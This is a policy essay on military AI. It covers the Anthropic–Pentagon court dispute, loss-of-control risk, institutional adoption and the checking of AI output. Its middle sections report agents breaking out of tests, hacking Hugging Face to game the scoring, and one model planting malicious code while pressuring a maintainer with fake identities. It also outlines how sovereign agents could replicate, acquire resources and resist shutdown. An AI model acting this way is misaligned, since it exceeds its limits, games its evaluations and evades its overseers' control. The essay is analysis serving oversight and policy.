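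The Pentagon's best argument is that an officer with eight minutes to decide cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Its fear of sabotage has less support. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

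Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
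|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
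| Advance notice | The Pentagon had to give it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different legal definitions explain part of the split, but the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so opacity cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

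On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December the court had not announced a decision, and the label under the 2018 law remained in force. By then the Pentagon had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

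### Who should set the limits

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses because this makes operations uncertain. His position also has a democratic argument in its favour, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court's majority likewise left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

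Company limits are also easy to get around. If ten firms can supply a capable model, nine refusals change little.

However, a developer may know better than any legislature where its own model fails. A parachute maker can refuse to certify its product above a certain weight, and nobody would call that a veto over airborne operations. Anthropic's refusal on autonomous warfare was largely a similar judgment about its product's limits, although a parachute maker would normally let the army run its own tests and accept the risk. Its refusal on surveillance was more about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Legislatures exist to settle such questions, and they can bind every supplier at once.

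*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a technical way to separate the two roles. The state would own the software that sets limits, keeps records and requires human approval, and companies would supply interchangeable models underneath it. The design is untested, and it would not settle what the limits should be, since a government in full control of the software could switch them all off.

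Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) proposes that Congress write limits into the 2027 defence bill. The Pentagon's own contract policy strengthens the case, because once suppliers have to accept any lawful use, the law is the main outside limit left. But Congress is slow, and a rule based on how reliable models are in 2026 could soon be out of date. Congress would do better to decide which choices must stay with people, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and to leave reliability to testing involving both the Pentagon and developers.

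Such testing depends on developers being frank about their models' weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A supplier facing that risk has a reason not to disclose what its model cannot safely do.

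## The view that very capable AI will itself become a threat

Even an honest supplier may not know what its model will do. People who see very capable AI as a threat think this ignorance becomes more dangerous as models improve. They fear AI that acts on its own aims, or that gives overwhelming power to whoever controls it, more than any particular weapon.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology urged policymakers to consider what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal could ask a model to do.

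A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model and also the one that poses the greatest risk from misalignment. Suppose an older model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000 and does 10,000 tasks a year, causing ten incidents. A newer model that oversteps in one task out of 10,000, but does a million tasks a year because people trust it more, causes 100. People will probably also trust it with more important work.

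Some people building these models share the worry. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023.

### How an AI could come to have its own aims

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, not by writing goals into it, so the model may learn to pursue whatever earns the score, which is not always what they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to interrupt. An AI could therefore resist shutdown without malice or a wish to live, because it could not finish its task if it stopped running.

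This argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will pursue goals over long periods. An agent that works on one task for an afternoon has little use for resources beyond what the task needs. But customers want agents that can work for weeks without help, which gives developers a commercial reason to build the kind of AI the argument describes.

### RAND's five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the US Senate a wider list of dangers, which he had developed with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND.

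AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", an invention that gives a decisive advantage to the first country to have it. An example would be software that disables all of a rival's air defences and command networks on the same night. Few inventions have had such an effect.

A slower danger is a shift in the balance of power. If two economies start equal, and AI lets one grow at 10 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first will be nearly twice as large after ten years. It could then afford an army nearly twice as large at the same tax rate.

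AGI could also help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction by tutoring them. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. A group of 100,000 specialists probably contains nobody like that, but 100 million people with an expert tutor would include about 100. Many of them would still lack the materials and laboratory skill.

The problem closest to the view that very capable AI will itself become a threat is AI that acts independently in world affairs and departs from its intended purpose. For example, an AI that runs a country's power grid and has been told to avoid blackouts might lock out engineers who want to cut power to one district for repairs.

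The pursuit of AGI could cause instability even if nobody achieves it. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold for AGI "potentially unknowable", so a government could not be sure whether a rival had crossed it. If it wrongly believed the rival was months away from AGI, it might bomb the rival's data centres. Some strategists propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

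NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* summarizes a June 2025 talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. A country that speeds up its research to get a wonder weapon first will frighten its rivals and have less time to check that it can control its own AI. Keeping powerful models from the public makes them harder for terrorists to misuse, but leaves more power with the few firms and governments that have them.

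People who accept this list could therefore still disagree about what a government should do. Someone who worries most about wonder weapons could accept the adoption view and favor racing, while someone who worries most about independent AI would want to slow down, because winning the race does not protect a country from a machine it cannot control.

### From persistent to sovereign agents

*Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 CNAS report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, describes how independent AI could permanently escape human control. They write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Hermes (2026) sets out the stages of such an escape in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a summary on a blog written by an AI agent.

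A persistent agent runs outside human control but still pursues a fixed goal that it could complete, such as passing a test. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival with no end point. Minimal sovereignty takes two abilities: keeping its own model and computers running, and changing its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds five more:

- acquiring resources
- growing a population of agents spread over many computers
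- coordinating those agents
- resisting shutdown
- improving itself

An example with invented figures shows how these abilities reinforce one another. An agent that rents computers for $100 a day and earns $120 a day writing software online saves $600 in 30 days. If that is enough to set up a copy that earns as much, and every copy does the same, the population doubles each month and passes 1,000 after ten months. Defenders would have to find and shut down more than half of the copies every month to shrink the population. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* adds that such swarms could use several companies' models and dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely hard to dismantle.

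If the agent earns only $90 a day, however, it runs out of money and stops. The threat therefore depends largely on whether an agent without an owner can cover its costs while competing with legitimate ones. The agent also needs a model that nobody can take away, such as one that anyone can download. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut the agent off.

Better security at AI companies would not rule out this outcome. An agent might escape during testing or from a commercial deployment, but a person might also release one on purpose. *On the Loose* reports that its author has met people, some well funded, who said they intended to do this as performance art or out of conviction.

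### Degrees of loss of control

Some losses of control would be reversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, grade such events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). The examples in the table are invented.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, and too little economic damage for US agencies to count it as a national-level event | An agent deletes a supplier's records, and staff restore them from a backup |
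| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Agents disrupt bank payments for weeks, until governments close several data centres |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm | Humanity dies out |

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push people to give AI systems more and more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". AI systems would then have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misaligned aims or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They advise developers and users to give an AI system only the access that its task requires.

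They also argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. The argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and safeguards halve it every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. The conclusion depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI's access grows.

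### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

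Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they worked together to find a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

METR's evidence is unusually detailed but imperfect. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

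The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs (about 8 percent of the total). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took all 19 actions.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm but treated the case as a serious security incident.

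Both incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions to complete a task, and the Hugging Face attack shows that an agent may recognise a limit and still break it. Neither incident shows that an agent had an aim that lasted beyond the task. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others, which an agent intent on survival would be unlikely to do. The agents also rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

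The agents' willingness to give up their own runs is still troubling, because nobody had assigned them the shared project they were serving. The inquiry also covered only events up to 13 July, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. On current evidence, the agents were persistent at most, and the damage was closer to Deviation than to anything worse. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, nevertheless calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. One reason it could be the last is that more capable agents may be better at avoiding notice.

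### Whether the test conditions explain the behaviour

Sceptics can object that these incidents are weak evidence about how publicly available models behave, because evaluators had removed the safeguards that protect the public. The UK institute gave the models internet access and switched off their filters against misuse. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that neither model was commercially available in the form the institute tested. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

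The objection is strongest for four other incidents that Anthropic found in its own evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. An agent that attacks what it believes is a simulated target may be doing exactly what it was told to do.

That explanation does not fit the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Filters against misuse block dangerous requests and actions but do not necessarily change what the model would do without them. Some government users will also need to remove these filters. A military hacking unit has little use for a model that refuses to hack, and the Pentagon wants contracts that allow any lawful use.

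OpenAI also had its own safeguards, which failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a public chatbot would misbehave, but a better guide to what might happen inside an AI laboratory or a military cyber command.

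### Why a government may have no procedure

Mitre began his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. A government might have no procedure for acting on such news, partly because officials have not agreed on what to look for. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count any AI behavior contrary to the system's instructions as a loss of control. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement on safety research, also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The Hugging Face attack would meet the first definition but not the second.

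Government agencies may also miss the warning sign, because intelligence services watch foreign states and armed groups, while the evidence would be in a private company's logs, and the company itself might not have noticed it. California now requires developers to report incidents of this kind. But a duty to report does not establish who may order a company to shut down a model, or on what evidence.

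False alarms make that decision harder. Suppose companies report 1,000 incidents a year, two of which are early signs of a disaster. A screening method that catches 90 percent of the real signs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other incidents would produce, on average, about 50 false alarms and fewer than two real ones. A government is unlikely to close a major AI company over an alarm that is wrong 96 times out of 100, but it could order a closer look at each flagged incident.

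*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes using indications and warning, a graded approach that intelligence agencies already use. Analysts list in advance the observable steps that would come before an attack, watch for them, and raise the alert level as more appear. For AI, an agent's first contact with a computer outside its assigned network might require a call to a named official, and evidence that it had copied its own model might require the developer to disconnect it.

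Such a list needs data from past incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated for motives, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Sovereign Agents* recommends mandatory incident reporting, legal liability for anyone who releases a sovereign agent, and a joint body of companies and government. Its model for that body is the Conficker Working Group, which brought technology firms together in 2009 to fight a computer worm.

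RAND has begun running exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Officials who take part could learn which legal powers and phone numbers they lack before a real crisis occurs.

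## The view that institutions will decide how much AI changes

People who hold the institutional view expect organisational failures, such as missing legal powers and phone numbers, to matter more than the next advance in AI. They argue that an invention changes the balance of power only as organisations learn to use it, which requires new skills and procedures and usually takes decades. They therefore think the lasting problem for a state is how to adapt its agencies to AI while keeping control of it.

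### Invention, application and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They divide technological change into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a program that searches intelligence reports. Diffusion spreads the product through society, which may require organisations to restructure and governments to change the law. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not by itself make diffusion faster.

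Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy.

AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

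Access to a product is also a poor measure of its use. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "deployment is not diffusion". A study they cite found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The Pentagon's figures need the same caution. GenAI.mil has 1.5 million daily users, about half the staff with access. If each spent ten minutes of an eight-hour day on it, that would account for about 1 percent of the department's working time.

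People who hold this view think slow diffusion also helps people keep control of AI. Organisations try software on small jobs before they trust it with large ones, so a system that misreads instructions should fail early, when it does little damage. They favour audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs over restricting who may build powerful models, because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

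However, they exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. Applying their view to national security therefore requires other evidence.

### How armies adopted electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, look for that evidence in the history of electricity. Electricity took many decades to spread through the different branches of the armed forces, which found many uses for it, including wireless telegraphs to coordinate fleets, searchlights to defend forts at night and electric motors for submarines. It also made the factories that supplied them more productive.

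Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology like electricity favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to benefit fully from electrification. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows the same pattern, a country will need engineers, data and power stations to overtake its rivals, as well as the ability to copy their weapons.

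The comparison is suggestive, but Russia also went through a world war, a revolution and a civil war between 1904 and 1930, which would have slowed electrification anyway. AI may also spread more easily than electricity did because, unlike a generator, it can be copied at almost no cost and might help reorganize the workplaces that adopt it.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why organisations might matter more as AI improves. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, and judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. When a product becomes cheaper, people want more of what they use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Cheaper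 machine predictions should therefore make good data and human judgement more valuable.

In the hypothetical missile warning, the model's 70 percent chance of an attack is a prediction. Suppose the commander can only strike or hold back. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *W* the harm from striking a rival that was only conducting an exercise, and *L* the harm from holding back before a real attack. Striking causes less expected harm than holding back only when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *L*).

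If a mistaken strike is twice as harmful as a mistaken delay, the threshold is 67 percent and she should strike. If it is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75 percent and she should hold back. With the same prediction, the right decision depends on how the two harms compare, and more satellite images would not settle that.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the best division of labour to depend on the data and on how clearly people can state their goals:

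| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies a target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Military operations often combine poor data with difficult judgement. Where a commander can specify her judgement in advance, AI lets her apply it to thousands of cases and centralise control. Where she can't, junior staff have to interpret more predictions and make more decisions themselves, so an army needs better-educated people. Opponents will also adapt. They may corrupt the data, change how they fight so that old predictions fail, or try to divide an alliance over its war aims. The two authors therefore expect AI to make some wars longer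 and less decisive.

Their argument applies better to image-classification software than to today's agents, which can also propose goals and argue for them. A model could estimate *W* and *L* from doctrine and past decisions, although someone would still have to decide whether to accept those values. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), warns that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. An army that needs more judgement may still give its commander only eight minutes to decide.

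### What slows military adoption

Practitioners mostly blame organisations for the slow adoption of AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would help or hinder the US military in adopting it, the most common theme was whether staff understood the technology. One respondent thought that the military that learned fastest would beat its rivals even if its AI was slightly worse. Many others pointed to units keeping data in separate, incompatible systems, a problem that classification rules make worse.

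About a quarter of the answers on obstacles mentioned slow and outdated procurement. Many respondents also blamed a culture with little tolerance for failed programmes, which makes it hard for staff to experiment. Others said that officials without technical expertise depend on vendors whose claims they cannot check. An agency in that position could adopt AI quickly without being in control of it.

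These answers show what frustrates insiders, but not how much each obstacle slows adoption. Money is probably not the main constraint. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He described the contest with China as an "adoption competition" between organisational cultures.

An organisation has to do more to use agents than chatbots, because agents need access to its systems, data they can read and someone responsible for what they do. They also need to be reliable, which is different from being accurate on average. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring the two separately. Suppose two agents each plan 95 of 100 supply routes correctly. If one always fails on the same five mountain roads, staff can plan those by hand, but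 if the other fails on a different five each day, staff have to check all 100 and save much less work.

Some of the friction is deliberate. Brookings noted that the US system distributes power over national security to constrain action, and that more information might only produce more indecision. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board will have to judge whether a slow approval process wastes time or is the step at which someone notices that the software doesn't work.

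### Why war speeds up adoption

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that armed forces lack many of the constraints that slow companies down. A company that releases a bad product may be sued and lose customers, but when an army's software fails, taxpayers pay for it and civilians may die. Fear of rivals encourages early adoption, and secrecy hides errors from courts and the press. Hegseth's AI strategy adds a financial incentive, because exercises that use too little AI can have their funding reviewed.

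Recent wars support the argument. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a roughly 700-fold increase. Ukraine's defence technology accelerator, Brave1, lets foreign companies test weapons at the front without waiting months for permits. US forces reportedly used Claude at the start of operations in Iran less than a day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

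This is much faster than electrification, but the number of targets measures output, not military advantage. Outsiders also do not know how many of Israel's targets were correct. Some of the speed came from earlier preparation, since the US Army had been testing Maven since 2020, six years before its use in Iran. The institutional view therefore seems right that preparation matters, but wrong if it assumes that adoption must take decades.

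Rapid adoption also makes the view much less reassuring about control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not seen countries racing each other to adopt AI haphazardly. They were discussing civilian AI, so Hegseth's later order to deploy new models within 30 days does not refute them. But an army that follows such an order has little time to try a model on small jobs first.

### Whether AI is improving too fast for institutions

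The institutional view differs from the AI-threat view on how fast AI will bring change. If AI could do AI research, each generation might speed up work on the next until institutions could no longer keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on speed are safety trials, regulation and people's habits, not the software. They concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

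They also expect AI to take over more of its own development gradually, and note that developers already rely on it heavily. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in summer 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. The signatories see the work at first hand, but their letter does not measure how much AI is speeding up research.

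Automating only part of AI research would have a limited effect. If engineering takes 60 percent of a project's time, and choosing and judging experiments takes the other 40 percent, agents that cut the engineering time to zero would make the project 2.5 times as fast. Only better judgement or faster experiments could speed it up further.

The pace of change also depends on how quickly developers can test what they build. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand their trials. Planning a war is more like driving than chess, since an army cannot fight the same war thousands of times to see which plan works. Rapid progress on problems that a computer can check is therefore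 strong evidence of fast invention but much weaker evidence of fast diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction turned out to be wrong, their case that people working with AI can stay in control of it would be weaker. Persuasion is hard to test because people in an experiment usually risk little. In one study they discuss, some participants stood to lose only a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

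Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on the definition. The practitioners' median date of 2032 was for human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said AI would never reach it. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus uses a lower standard, defining "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor report that forecasters gave this a 95 percent chance of happening by 2040, but argue that exam results do not show whether AI can replace professionals. Both forecasts are about when AI will have an ability, and an army might take years longer to use it well.

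Slow adoption may not give institutions as much time as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. They argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the Hugging Face attack harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so slow adoption did not delay the harm. The essay *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI could arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies.

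### What would show that diffusion is no longer the bottleneck

To judge whether slow adoption is still limiting AI's effects, Narayanan and Kapoor propose watching how quickly people adopt new applications, especially for tasks where mistakes are serious. Higher test scores would not show that this limit had gone. For an intelligence agency, a useful measure would be the time from a model's release until half of the agency's assessments rely on it with no rise in errors. The Pentagon's 30-day target covers only when staff get access.

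A more telling sign would be AI agents that do the work of adoption themselves. If they could clean up an army's incompatible data, connect its systems and rewrite its procedures in weeks, better AI would remove the obstacles that practitioners complain about. Countries with weak technology industries might then use AI as effectively as the leaders, which would contradict the pattern Ding and Dafoe found with electricity.

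An army could test this directly by giving the same AI agents to two brigades, only one of which has trained staff and well-organised data. Suppose that in the first year AI makes planning 40 percent faster in the prepared brigade and 10 percent faster in the other, with equally good plans. Preparation would hardly matter any more if a newer model raised those figures to 45 and 42 percent, but it would matter more than in the first year if they rose to 70 and 15 percent.

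## Can leaders use knowledge they cannot check?

An army with trained staff and well-organized data still has to decide when to trust the output of its AI systems. Leaders have long relied on knowledge they could not check themselves. A president relies on physicists to verify the physics of a nuclear warhead, and those physicists can catch one another's mistakes. With AI, there may be nobody on the staff who can check the output in the time available.

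The simplest form of knowledge scale is volume, where machines produce more reports, translations and labelled images than people can read. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), estimates that the AI chips in the United States could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. The second form is inference, where a model combines facts that are not secret to work out something a government meant to hide. The third is discovery, where AI finds a method or a weakness that human experts did not foresee. More human readers would help with volume, but not much with inference or discovery, because officials do not know what to look for.

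### Cheap and costly checks

Whether a leader can use a machine's claim depends largely on how hard it is to check. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it on paper in a minute. RSA, a common type of encryption, relies on the same imbalance, with numbers hundreds of digits long. An official could test whether a machine can break RSA without understanding its method. Her staff would create a key, give the machine the public half and see whether it returned the secret half.

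A leader has no such test for the claim that a rival's president is bluffing. She could wait to see what he does, but by then the claim would be useless.

When ideas are cheap to check, it is also worthwhile to have AI generate many that are unlikely to work. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, compares two ways to look for a faster method of factoring large numbers. Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, cost $1.44 million a year and might have one promising idea a year. AI agents can produce and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, the agents are better value even if each of their ideas is only one four-millionth as likely to work as the mathematicians' idea.

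But if each idea needs a $10,000 trial at sea, an agent's idea would have to be at least 1/145 as likely to work. Generous and colleagues list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are cheap to check. That seems optimistic, because a detector can pass every simulation and still fail in the ocean.

### What to check when there is too much to read

Suppose a hypothetical intelligence staff receives 2,000 machine-written assessments a day and has time to check 240, or 12 percent. If 2 percent of the assessments are wrong, the staff receives 40 errors a day. If it chooses which assessments to check at random, it will catch about five of those errors on average and leave about 35 unread.

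They could start with the assessments that matter most. Suppose officials will act on 200 of the 2,000 that day. The staff checks all 200 and uses the other 40 checks on a random sample of the remaining 1,800. The table compares the two methods in two cases, each with 40 errors in total. The errors are spread evenly in the first case, and the important 200 have an error rate of 5 percent in the second.

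| Where the errors are | How staff choose what to check | Errors left unread | Unread errors among the important 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | At random | 35 | 3.5 |
| Spread evenly | Important ones first | 35 | 0 |
| More common in the important 200 | At random | 35 | 9 |
| More common in the important 200 | Important ones first | 29 | 0 |

If errors are spread evenly, checking the most important reports first doesn't catch more of them, but the errors it misses are in reports that nobody is about to act on. It helps more if errors cluster where the stakes are high, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Philip Reiner write in the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that early military AI failed where the data was dirtiest and the stakes highest.

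However, another model will probably have to pick out the important 200, because there is too much material for people to read first. If it files 20 of them as routine, and 2 percent of those are wrong, people will miss an important error every two or three days. The reports it misfiles may also be the unusual ones, such as the first sign of a new weapon.

The 40 random daily checks are worth keeping because they provide an estimate of the error rate among the unread assessments. Over 30 days, 1,200 checks yield about 24 errors, which is enough to place that rate roughly between 1 and 3 percent.

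The example assumes that a reader who checks an assessment can tell whether it is wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a claim that a ship in a photograph is a tanker, but not for a plan for a military campaign.

### Plans that look like mistakes

In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided to march deep into enemy territory, abandon his supply lines and attack the Confederate city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman, an able general, expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. They also cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a mistake until it helped win the game.

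The comparison leaves out the reckless plans that failed. Suppose a good staff would reject 100 plans as reckless, but ten of them would win. The staff cannot tell which ten, and a commander who accepts all 100 will lose 90 times. Sherman at least knew Grant and trusted him. AlphaGo's move was easy to test, because the game was soon over and no lives were at stake.

Hill and Blair don't expect an AI's explanations to help much, since its stated reasons may not be its real ones. They propose borrowing a method from artillery, which fires only when separate calculations of the aim agree. Several independently developed AIs would work on the same problem. If they agreed, their recommendation would go to the commander, and people would investigate any disagreement.

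This works better when the models' errors are independent. If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same false report about the enemy's supplies, all three will be wrong in about one case in 20.

The method could also reject the plans that Hill and Blair hope to use. If only one of three models proposes a march like Grant's, the plan goes to human reviewers, who will probably object as Sherman did. The method therefore seems better at catching blunders than at recognising brilliant plans. Artillery crews can also see where their first shell lands and correct their aim. A commander can sometimes do the same by trying a plan on a small scale, but Grant could not, because his plan required him to abandon his supply line completely.

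### Judging a forecaster by its record

A leader who cannot check a forecast can still check the forecaster's record. If a model has given 100 past events a 70 percent chance and about 70 of them happened, the leader has some reason to trust its next 70 percent forecast. Ten events would be too few, because even if each had only an even chance, seven or more would happen about one time in six.

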